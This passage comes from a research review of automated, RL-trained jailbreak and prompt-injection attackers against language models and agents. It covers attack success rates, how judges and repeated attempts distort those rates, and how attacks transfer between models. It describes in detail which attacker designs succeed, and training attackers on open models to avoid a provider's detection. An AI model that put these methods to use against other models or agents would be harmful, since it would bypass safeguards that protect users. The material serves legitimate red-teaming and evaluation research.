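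In another variant, the policy built its prompt one word or word fragment at a time, and this never succeeded. Chen and colleagues took this as support for their small set of edits. The failure shows how hopeless the search is when a policy must choose from a whole vocabulary at every step with almost no successes to guide it. It is weak evidence about attackers in general, since later teams have trained language models to write whole prompts that work.

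The study by Mohammedalamen and colleagues took this design apart to see which pieces mattered. Their attacker raised success on Llama 3.2 1B from 13.75% to 36.8%. There are several reasons not to credit all of that gain to learning:

- The baseline was the bare harmful question. The trained attacker started from hand-written jailbreak templates and added its own successful edits to the collection, so the gain combines the value of the templates with that of the policy. A run with the same templates and random edits would have separated the two.
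- The baseline is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 25.6%.
- The success measure was text similarity plus a check for refusal words. Average similarity rose only from 0.58 to 0.63, and some of the reference answers may themselves have been refusals, which Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge could inflate the success rates.

All four targets were also small open-weight models, with about 4 billion parameters or fewer.

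The comparisons within the study are more useful than its headline numbers. Adding five edits to the original five made the attacker worse because the policy had more options to test with the same number of attempts. Training on 20 questions worked better than training on 5 or all 520. A one-off bonus for reaching high similarity made no measurable difference. Mohammedalamen and colleagues concluded that graded rewards and long episodes (more edits before each restart) were the main causes of success. That holds for the Llama models, but on Qwen3 4B the yes-or-no reward and the shortest episodes did best.

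### Writing the whole prompt

A language model that writes the entire prompt can produce attacks that no fixed set of edits would reach, but it can also go wrong in many more ways. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B in three stages. It first imitated about 2,000 examples of known attack strategies, each with a written plan. It then practised writing varied prompts that stayed on the subject of the request, without contacting any target. Finally, it attacked the weakened copies described earlier. Asking the model to plan its attack before writing it helped only after the imitation stage.

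On HarmBench, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 76.5% of requests with GPT-3.5, 62% with GPT-4o, 47% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 36% with Claude 3.5. These models are now several generations old. A version that skipped the imitation stage reached 53.5% on GPT-4o and 30.5% on Gemini, so the strategies learned by imitation account for part of the result. The best other attack in the comparison reached 49% on GPT-4o.

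Hu and colleagues later ran the released version of this attacker on the same benchmark, and their results show how much the success rate depends on how testers measure it. Guo and colleagues had reported 58.5% on Llama 3 8B, while Hu and colleagues measured 6.0% with one attempt per request and 64.5% with 120. Hu and colleagues also counted a reply as a failure if it contained any phrase from a long list of refusals, but the number of attempts probably explains most of the gap between 58.5% and 6.0%.

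An attacker is more useful to a red team if it can take on a new goal without retraining. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to build one from Qwen3 8B. They trained it on 15 goals described in plain language, mostly kinds of offensive text such as insults, threats and slurs. They held back six others, mostly related to code, including malware and programs that call nonexistent software packages. A much larger model turned each goal into specific examples and suggested ways to disguise the request, and the small model used these to write the attack.

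Success rose from 33.9% to 85% on goals from training and from 20.9% to 29.4% on the new goals. A language model judged the first set and fixed detection programs judged the second, so 85% and 29.4% are not comparable. Still, the gains of 51 and 8.5 points suggest that most of the learning was specific to the trained goals. Another version of the attacker reached 37.8% on the new goals, but it had not done best on the validation data, so someone choosing a version in advance would not have picked it. Results on some of the new goals peaked after one pass through the training data and then declined.

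The detectors also make the results less certain. Success was zero on some new goals because the larger model had changed the details so much that the goals no longer matched what the detector checked for. The malware detector missed code in some languages, and it also counted replies in which the target refused the exact request but supplied related code. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that only a security expert could easily judge how dangerous such a partial answer is.

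Hu and colleagues showed that a safety-trained model can become an effective red-teamer, which Beutel and colleagues had avoided relying on. The attacker's own refusals can still slow training. In one case they describe, its best output for several rounds was a refusal to write the attack, and it first succeeded only after training had made it less likely to refuse.

### Learning during the attack

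The weights of attackers such as Jailbreak-R1 are fixed once training ends, so even if the 50th attempt at a request nearly works, the 51st comes from the same weights as the first. Red-TTT keeps training while it attacks. It makes a batch of attempts at one request, updates a small set of added weights, and uses them for the next batch. It discards those weights and starts again for each new request.

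Hu and colleagues compared Red-TTT with making the same number of attempts, 120 per request, without learning. They used three starting attackers and four targets: Llama 3 8B, gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and GPT-4.1 mini, the only closed model among them. Learning raised average success from 55.9% to 72.4% and helped in all 12 combinations, by 9 to 23 points. It also succeeded on 23% to 69% of the requests for which all 120 attempts without learning had failed. In the one combination where they tested many more attempts, the attacker that didn't learn needed about 17 times as many to match Red-TTT.

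Ordinary group-relative training would not have produced these gains, because it raises the average score, while an attacker needs only one success per request. Hu and colleagues therefore changed the update to put most of its weight on the few best attempts, and reused the best prompts from earlier rounds. With the untrained attacker and Llama 3 8B, the full method reached 66%, compared with 50% using the usual group-relative advantages and 49% with no learning. Removing other parts one at a time also lowered the result, mostly to between 46% and 50%. A method that depends on so many parts may need careful tuning.

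The comparison is slightly less even than "equal sampling" suggests, because Hu and colleagues did not count the calls that asked the target to rate its own replies, which supplied part of the graded reward. An outsider attacking a closed model would have to pay for those calls. Still, doubling the number of attempts would not have closed the gap in the combination that needed 17 times as many.

The choice of judge matters more. Hu and colleagues had Gemini re-score the replies obtained with the untrained starting attacker. Averaged over the four targets, the benefit of learning fell from 19 points under the original judge to 9 when Gemini used the same instructions, and to 7.5 when stricter instructions required the reply to be useful. Learning still helped on every target.

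### Attacks that use several turns

These attackers mostly make many attempts of one message each. A multi-turn attack builds up over one conversation, so the target's earlier replies become part of the text it continues. This makes it harder to identify which of the attacker's messages led to a success, just as it is hard to identify which piece of advice helped an agent through a long task.

There is little evidence on whether the extra turns are worthwhile. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues varied the number of steps before clearing the models' memory of the exchange, longer sequences worked better on the Llama models, five steps worked best on Qwen3 4B, and the number made almost no difference on Tiny Aya. Hu and colleagues tested X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack run by several cooperating models, and measured a success rate of 21.5% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 77.0% for Red-TTT. But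 they scored only the final prompt for each request, which may undervalue a method that relies on earlier turns.

An attacker can also use a record of earlier attempts, even when the target keeps none. RLbreaker's policy sees only the current prompt. *TrailBlazer* (Yoon, Qian and colleagues, 2026) kept RLbreaker's edits and reward but gave the policy a record of recent attempts, including the edit chosen, the score and whether the target refused. Another component learned which attempts were most relevant to the current prompt. The paper reports that the record alone raised success against open-weight models, and that weighting the attempts by relevance also reduced the number of calls.

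A text record of earlier attempts may be less useful to an attacker that is a language model. PAIR puts earlier prompts, replies and scores into the attacker's own prompt, and in the tests by Hu and colleagues it averaged 14%, far below simple repeated sampling with the same number of attempts. Guo and colleagues measured 32.5% for PAIR on Llama 3 8B, against 11% to 15% in the tests by Hu and colleagues, so its low score may come partly from how Hu and colleagues set it up.

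### Is training worth it?

The three starting attackers in the Red-TTT experiments were ReNeLLM, Jailbreak-R1, and the same 7B model without attack training. ReNeLLM, which researchers designed by hand in 2024, has a language model with no attack training rewrite requests using a fixed set of methods. The table gives each attacker's average success over the four targets, calculated from the results that Hu and colleagues report for each target.

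| Starting attacker | One attempt | 120 attempts | 120 attempts with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 5.5% | 38.1% | 57.3% |
| Hand-designed rewriting (ReNeLLM) | 10.0% | 68.3% | 80.9% |
| Trained in advance (Jailbreak-R1) | 10.1% | 61.4% | 79.0% |

Training in advance clearly helped. With 120 attempts, Jailbreak-R1's success rate was 23 percentage points higher than the untrained model's. But the hand-designed procedure added 30 points and beat Jailbreak-R1 on three of the four targets. With a single attempt, Jailbreak-R1 won on three of the four, but on two of those it led by only one or two requests out of 200.

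Against these targets, existing knowledge of jailbreaks helped at least as much as the offline training of a 7B model, part of which consisted of imitating known strategies. The hand-designed procedure may benefit more from repetition because it picks its rewrites at random, which keeps its attempts varied, while a trained policy tends to favour what worked before. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Jailbreak-R1 is also only one trained attacker, and it had no chance to adapt to these targets before the test.

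Training seems more valuable when it is done against the target. Learning during the attack added 19 points to the untrained model, 18 to Jailbreak-R1 and 13 to the hand-designed procedure, which had the least room to improve. Combining human design with learning gave the best average in the table. A provider that tests its model only with a trained attacker could therefore miss faults that an older, simpler method would find. An attacker who can't train a model can still get much of the benefit by using published procedures and making many attempts.

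## How success is measured and how well current closed models resist

Every attacker in the Red-TTT experiments succeeded far more often with 120 attempts at each request than with one. Attack success rates also depend on which harmful requests the researchers chose, how strict their judge was, and whether the provider's filters were running. Research teams rarely make the same choices, so rates from different papers are seldom comparable.

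### Attempts, goals and repetition

Some researchers measure success as the share of attempts that succeed. Others measure it as the share of goals (the harmful requests an attacker starts from) on which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per goal is also 5% if all 50 successes fall on the same five goals, but it is 50% if each falls on a different goal.

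*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an unequal comparison in well-known work. The designers of Generation Exploitation reported that their attack succeeded 89% of the time on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for an older attack, GCG. But they drew 392 answers to each request for their own attack and picked the one that looked most harmful, while GCG got a single answer.

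The formula for N independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, shows how much repetition matters. With a 2% chance per attempt, ten attempts succeed at least once about 18% of the time, and 120 attempts do so

1 − 0.98<sup>120</sup> ≈ 91%

of the time. Repetition can achieve a lot even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with its choice of words set to be unusually random. For 83% of the requests, their judge accepted at least one reply. An earlier study had reported 31% for a single attempt at the same requests and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, which had about 50 tries, although its judge was not identical. A fair comparison between attacks therefore allows each the same number of attempts, as Hu and colleagues did.

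Real attempts are not independent in the way the formula assumes. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 against strong prompt injections. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the attacks would have succeeded 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

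As in the Red-TTT experiments, the reason may be that some goals are much harder than others. If half the goals give way on 4% of attempts and the other half never do, the average is still 2% per attempt, but 120 attempts break only about 50% of the goals instead of 91%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences by drawing each goal's chance of success from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of goals still unbroken then shrinks in proportion to

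N<sup>−α</sup>,

where α is smaller when more of the goals are very hard. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted success at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Attacks can also change places as N grows. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random alterations to the text did worse than an attack called ADV-LLM on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th.

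Attempts at a single goal can depend on each other too. If the attacker repeats one prompt and the target always gives the same reply, 120 attempts are worth no more than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many of the replies were distinct. By contrast, if the attacker learns from refusals, its later attempts may be better than its early ones.

A modest change in the number of tries can reverse a ranking of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared repeated rewriting with a fixed science-fiction template on Vicuna 7B, an open-weight model. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it could get up to 25 answers per goal and the template got one. When both could get up to five, the template led by 50 points. The second comparison also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, which may explain part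 of the reversal.

### Which goals, and whose judgement

Some test requests labeled harmful are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues reused a set of 160 requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with only one of the ten requests in the political activities category would clearly break OpenAI's policy. When a model answers the other nine, the attack's measured success rate rises even though the model's safety training hasn't failed.

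In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to standardise how attacks are tested. They found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work, and showed that changing the length of the target's answers could shift the success rate by up to 30% when a judge looks for refusal phrases. Their benchmark fixes that length and contains 510 harmful behaviours, some of which come with a document or image that makes the request specific. One of the researchers spent ten minutes searching Google for each of 20 requests from several collections, and found answers to half of those from AdvBench, the older set that RLbreaker used, and to none of HarmBench's requests with accompanying documents.

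A measured success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. It succeeded on 96.0% of goals when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and on 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answer was. They read 50 of the replies from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The 96.0% is therefore clearly wrong, but the 2.7% is uncertain too, because nobody had checked the stricter judge against human labels.

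Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, did compare judges with people, using 596 answers that human annotators had labelled. HarmBench's own classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but by Gao's figures it also accepted about 16% of the harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for what this does to a result. If α is the true success rate, t the share of harmful answers the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers it wrongly accepts, the expected measured rate is

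tα + f(1 − α).

If the true rate were 5%, the rate measured with this judge would be 0.974 × 0.05 + 0.16 × 0.95 ≈ 20%. Gao proposes multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that really are harmful, which was 83.5%. That would lower the 20% only to about 17%, because the precision was measured on a sample in which 45% of answers were harmful, and precision falls when harmful answers are rarer. The judge would probably accept fewer harmless answers from a model that mostly gives flat refusals, which are easy to recognise. But even a judge that wrongly accepts only 1% of harmless answers has about a 70% chance of accepting at least one of 120, if its errors are independent.

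Judges can also miss harm. Gao asked three small language models to grade the same answers, and they missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful ones. Adding a one-sentence refusal before a harmful answer reversed 39% to 88% of the models' correct verdicts, but fewer than 1% of the classifier's.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance at identifying which of these answers people also considered harmful. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The answers were harder to judge than a random sample because one judge had already flagged them all, but a panel that reviews flagged answers faces the same kind of case.

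Attack success rates also depend on the setting in which a model works and the safeguards around it. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt without additional safeguards, and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none succeeded in 200 attempts, even without the safeguards.

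### The HackAgent study

One of the largest recent public tests of closed models comes from Nicola Franco at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used HackAgent, the institute's open-source attack toolkit, to test Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The study covers 7,826 harmful goals, from insults to malware, and four families of automated attack:

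- Tree search (TAP) develops several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest.
- Iterative rewriting (PAIR) revises a prompt after each refusal.
- Persuasion (PAP) rewords the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback from the target.
- Fixed disguises (h4rm3l) put the request into a cipher or a ready-made template.

The attacker was an open-weight model without refusals. These attacks are automated but don't necessarily use reinforcement learning. In tree search and iterative rewriting, the attacker uses the target's earlier replies or their scores, but its weights don't change. The results therefore don't directly measure what a prompt policy trained against these models could achieve.

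A scoring model flagged answers that appeared successful during the attacks, and five judge models from five companies then reviewed them. Franco counted an answer as a success only if at least four of the five judges agreed. The judges confirmed 3,217 of the 6,840 flagged answers and rejected the other 53%.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
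| Iterative rewriting (partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

This table counts a whole tree search as one attempt, however many prompts it sends, so the tree search rates are shares of goals. For the fixed disguises, it counts each goal six times, once per disguise, so the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 cover at most 1.0% of goals, which is still low. Familiar tricks like these seem to have nearly stopped working on the two models tested against them.

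Fable 5 resisted best, and its successor Fable 5.1 did worst on the attacks that all three models faced. The main change was that persuasion attacks succeeded about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. However, Franco used a newer attacker model on Fable 5.1 and did not repeat the Fable 5 tests with it. Franco argues that a generally stronger attacker should have raised the tree-search success rate by a similar factor, and it didn't. But the newer attacker may be better at persuasion specifically, so it is uncertain how much resistance declined.

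The models also differ in how often they answer. Opus 4.8 returned some text on 91.0% of attempts with tree search or persuasion, Fable 5.1 on 76.4% and Fable 5 on 56.1%. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates on all three: 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5's advantage under tree search therefore came mostly from returning more empty replies. Empty replies do stop attackers, but they may also block harmless users. The study doesn't establish what caused them. Some may come from the separate Anthropic classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests to Fable 5, which would fit the results by topic. Attacks aimed at developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 but never on either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where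 45.6% of attacks succeeded, and Fable 5 on misinformation, where 21.7% did.

These rates depend considerably on how many judges' votes are required. The combined rate for Opus 4.8 would be 8.68% with three votes out of five and 1.37% with all five. Fable 5 remains the most resistant under every rule, but Opus 4.8 does worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough. The judges also differed widely, with GPT-6 Astra Pro accepting 66.5% of the flagged answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%. AI4I's June 2026 edition of the study used three judges and required two votes, which put the rate for tree search against Opus 4.8 at 11.51% instead of 8.52%.

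Nobody has audited a large sample of the confirmed answers by hand. Franco read some of the unanimous ones and found that about a fifth opened like a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the attacker wanted. The same pattern misled the small judges in Gao's tests. Answers that the first scorer missed never went to the panel, so the true rates could be higher. But the study did not model a provider's full set of filters and monitoring, which would make attacks harder in practice.

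### A baseline without adaptive attack

In September 2026, Scale, a company that red-teams models for AI developers, ran a simpler test. It sent 1,849 prompts written by people to six models, each as a single message (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). A language model counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

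This test didn't adapt its prompts to the target, so it gives a baseline for attackers who send a prepared prompt and give up when it fails. It isn't quite a baseline for plain requests, because the prompts used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. The post doesn't name the models or report how often the judge was wrong. The gap between under 1% here and 5% to 9% for tree search doesn't measure how much adaptation helps, because the goals, judges and number of tries also differ. The gap between open and closed models within Scale's test is more informative, because all six models received the same prompts.

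### What a success is worth

A judge usually checks whether an answer looks harmful, but a harmful-looking answer may be wrong or already available elsewhere. Even the human annotators in Schwinn and colleagues' work labelled faulty code as harmful if the model had tried to comply. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures correctness separately. The tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. If a model usually answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% under a jailbreak, the tax is 25%.

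Jailbreaks seem to reduce performance less as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. Performance generally fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%. A strong model that has been jailbroken can thus answer questions well but be much less reliable at carrying out a whole project.

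Oathout and colleagues score the request and the reply separately. Graders rate how harmful the request is before reading the reply, then assess what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. For example, a working vulnerability scanner is rated medium severity if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user named a target.

After the US government restricted access to Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale in July 2026 for grading jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It had drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers add up scores on four axes:

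- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell at that time would be severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same behaviour would rate CJS-0. The HackAgent study makes no such distinction and counts an insult and a piece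 of malware as one success each.

A jailbreak's breadth matters because an attacker may need help with many steps. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning one method that very broadly bypasses its safeguards. The 620 harmful answers that Franco confirmed from the same model don't contradict this, because most came from tree search, which looks for a new prompt for each goal. A prompt policy would be hard to classify by breadth, because once trained it works on many tasks with little human effort, even if each prompt it writes works on only one.

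## Whether attacks learned on one model work on another

Training an attacker directly against a closed model is expensive and easy to notice. RL-Hammer, a recipe for training prompt injectors, has the attacker make 320 attempts at each of 310 goals, which sends the target about 99,000 hostile prompts. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, warn that providers may detect and ban anyone who sends that many. Training against an open-weight model avoids this, because the closed model's provider would see nothing until the attack was ready to use. Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained an attacker called Slingshot this way with 156 hours of processor time, which would cost about $300 at $2 an hour.

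The saving depends on whether attacks transfer, meaning that they work on a model the attacker did not train on. If they transfer reliably, a provider gains little by watching for attackers being trained on its model, but if they rarely do, attackers have to practise on that model, where the provider can see them. Harmless advice often transfers, as when the tax adviser trained with GPT-4.1 mini also helped GPT-5.2, but an attack has to get past safety training, which differs from model to model.

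### A prompt, a policy, or a policy that keeps learning

A finished prompt is the simplest thing to transfer. The GCG attack uses an open model's gradients to search for text that makes the model comply. Text it found using Vicuna and Guanaco, two early open models, worked more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1 and more than 85% on GPT-3.5, according to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026). The same paper shows one jailbreak prompt that drew unsafe text from both Llama 3 70B and OPT 125M, a model more than 500 times smaller. This is weak evidence of transfer, because OPT has no safety training to get past.

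A trained policy can write new prompts for goals that weren't in its training data, and can make several different attempts at each. But unless it reads the target's replies, it writes the same kinds of prompts for every target model.

A policy can also resume learning on the new target. Wen and colleagues trained an attacker on a small Llama model, then continued training it against GPT-4o. It had specialised in prompts that didn't work on GPT-4o, so it earned almost no reward and had little to learn from. In the Red-TTT experiments, by contrast, Jailbreak-R1 gained 18 percentage points by learning on new targets. It already succeeded on about 10% of first attempts, and its reward gave partial credit for failures.

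Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by training the attacker on an easy and a hard target together from the start. They had noticed that an attacker trained on an easy model sometimes found a strategy that also worked on the hard one, then lost it as it specialised further. They rewarded each prompt according to how many of the two targets it defeated, which can reinforce such a strategy before the attacker loses it. Their attacker succeeded on 98% of test goals against GPT-4o. But every training prompt also went to GPT-4o, so the method gives up the secrecy and low cost of training on an open model.

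### Slingshot and the misuse of tools

Slingshot sends messages to an agent that controls someone's email, bank account, travel bookings or workplace chat. It tries to make the agent use those tools in ways it would normally refuse, such as sending out a passport number, rather than reveal dangerous knowledge. The attacker has no tools of its own, and it messages the agent openly in a conversation instead of hiding instructions in a document. A simulated environment records whether the agent made the forbidden tool calls, so the main reward doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

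The attacker, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, was trained against the larger Qwen2.5 32B. Nellessen and Kachman tested it on 41 new tasks that the untrained attacker had achieved in at most 6% of attempts. They then tested a single-message version against other models without retraining it. The table shows the share of successful attempts. The untrained attacker ran once with plain instructions and once with advice on how to attack.

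| Target | Untrained, plain instructions | Untrained, attack advice | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (training target) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign 8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.1% | 0.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
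| Llama 4 Maverick | not reported | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The untrained attacker, given plain instructions, succeeded 40.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model. Training on Qwen raised that to 56.0%, a gain of only about 15 points. Nellessen and Kachman had chosen the tasks because the Qwen agent refused them, and Gemini was evidently more willing to do them. The results on DeepSeek V3.1, an open-weight model, are better evidence of transfer, because the success rate more than doubled. On the last three models in the table, training on Qwen made the attacker slightly worse.

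Meta-SecAlign 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training to resist prompt injection. Slingshot succeeded against it 39.2% of the time, more than three times as often as against the original. Nellessen and Kachman suggest that training against one kind of attack may weaken a model's other defences. Their result shows that a model trained to resist hidden instructions may be easy to misuse through open conversation. It doesn't show that the defence fails against prompt injection, because the defence relies on marking untrusted text, and they gave the model the attacker's messages as ordinary user text.

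### RL-Hammer across closed models

RL-Hammer trains a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write indirect prompt injections. The injections appear in the output of a tool that an agent uses, and an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's request, such as unlocking a door. Wen and colleagues trained separate attackers against several closed models and tested each attacker on the other models, using 100 goals from the InjecAgent benchmark. Every attacker except the one in the first row also trained on Llama 3.1 8B as its easy target.

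| Training target | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Meta-SecAlign 8B | 11% | 0% | 4% | 36% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 1% | 56% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 63% | 72% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 92% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 0% | 8% | 83% | 36% |
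| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26% | 0% | 24% | 8% | 77% |

The five attackers trained on these closed models succeeded on average 84% of the time against their own target and 19% of the time against the other four. An attacker trained on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary open model, always succeeded against that model but never against four of the five closed models. Training on Meta-SecAlign 8B, a hardened open model, worked better against the closed models, especially Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

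Transfer between two models can be much stronger in one direction. The attacker trained on GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time on GPT-4o, but the one trained on GPT-4o succeeded only 1% of the time on GPT-5. No attacker trained without GPT-5 exceeded 1% on it, including one trained on GPT-5 mini, which succeeded 92% of the time on its own target. A cheaper model from the same provider can therefore be a poor substitute for the target model when training an attacker.

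### New tasks as well as new models

Real attackers may also face tasks that differ from the ones they practised on. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) tested transfer to other models and other tasks with AutoInject, which trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write text that makes an injected instruction more effective. AutoInject normally starts training again for each pair of a user's task and an attacker's goal. For the transfer tests, the researchers sent strings that had worked on GPT-5 nano, unchanged, to other closed models. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent must choose the right tool and fill in details such as the recipient and amount of a payment.

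When the attacker's goal stayed the same and only the user's banking task varied, the strings succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 7.9% on GPT-4.1 nano, 2.5% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a second test, with eight combinations of tasks and goals from four kinds of work, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 55.8%. The difference between the two Gemini 2.5 Flash results suggests that the choice of tasks and strings can matter as much as the target model, though the higher figure is uncertain because it comes from only eight combinations.

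In the second test, the attacks also made the agents fail more often at the user's own task, which may lead the user to notice that something is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed that task 50.0% of the time without an attack and 6.7% with one. GPT-4o mini's completion rate fell from 75.0% to 37.5%. The strings generally did less damage to the user's task in the test with a fixed goal.

AutoInject did better than RL-Hammer on every new model in both tests, though not always by a clear margin. RL-Hammer's training budget was only 3,900 queries, a small fraction of what Wen and colleagues had used. *AutoDojo* (2026) shows how much the training budget can affect such comparisons. In its tests, RL-Hammer and another attacker, PISmith, both improved against nearly every defence when trained on their published schedules instead of a matched budget. AutoDojo's own attack still did best against eight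 of the defences.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on new tasks more than on new models. It trained an attacker with 4 billion parameters against Meta-SecAlign 8B, using 100 question-answering examples. With one attempt, the attacker succeeded 87% of the time on average across that training benchmark and 12 new ones, which included summarising reports and completing code. RL-Hammer, trained on the same examples, averaged 48%. The target model was the same throughout, so an attacker that finds a model's weakness in one kind of task can apparently exploit it in many others.

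Agents doing realistic tasks were harder to attack. On InjecAgent, which tests a single decision, PISmith succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-5 nano with one attempt. On AgentDojo, after training only on office tasks, it succeeded 24% of the time. Training on more varied tasks raised this to 52%, so the narrow training caused much of the gap. Both AgentDojo figures include some tasks from the part of the benchmark used in training, so they are probably higher than they would be on entirely new tasks.

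### Newer models and more reasoning

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used RL-Hammer's training method on more recent models while testing a defence that changes how much attention a model gives to untrusted text. An attacker trained directly against the closed model GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 36% of InjecAgent goals, while attackers trained on versions of the open-weight gpt-oss-20b never exceeded 6% on Luna. Training directly on the target therefore still helped a great deal, although it worked less well than it had on GPT-4o or GPT-5.

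Attacks learned on Luna transferred unevenly to open models. The attacker trained against Luna succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B but never on the version hardened with SecAlign. It succeeded 87% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, but that is weak evidence of transfer because gpt-oss-20b had been its easy target in training.

Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. Shilov and colleagues tested whether attacks learned at one setting work at another. The next table compares an attacker trained against ordinary gpt-oss-20b with one trained against a version hardened with SecAlign. Both attackers practised with their main target set to low reasoning effort.

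| Test model | Ordinary target, tested at low effort | Ordinary target, tested at medium effort | Hardened target, tested at low effort | Hardened target, tested at medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
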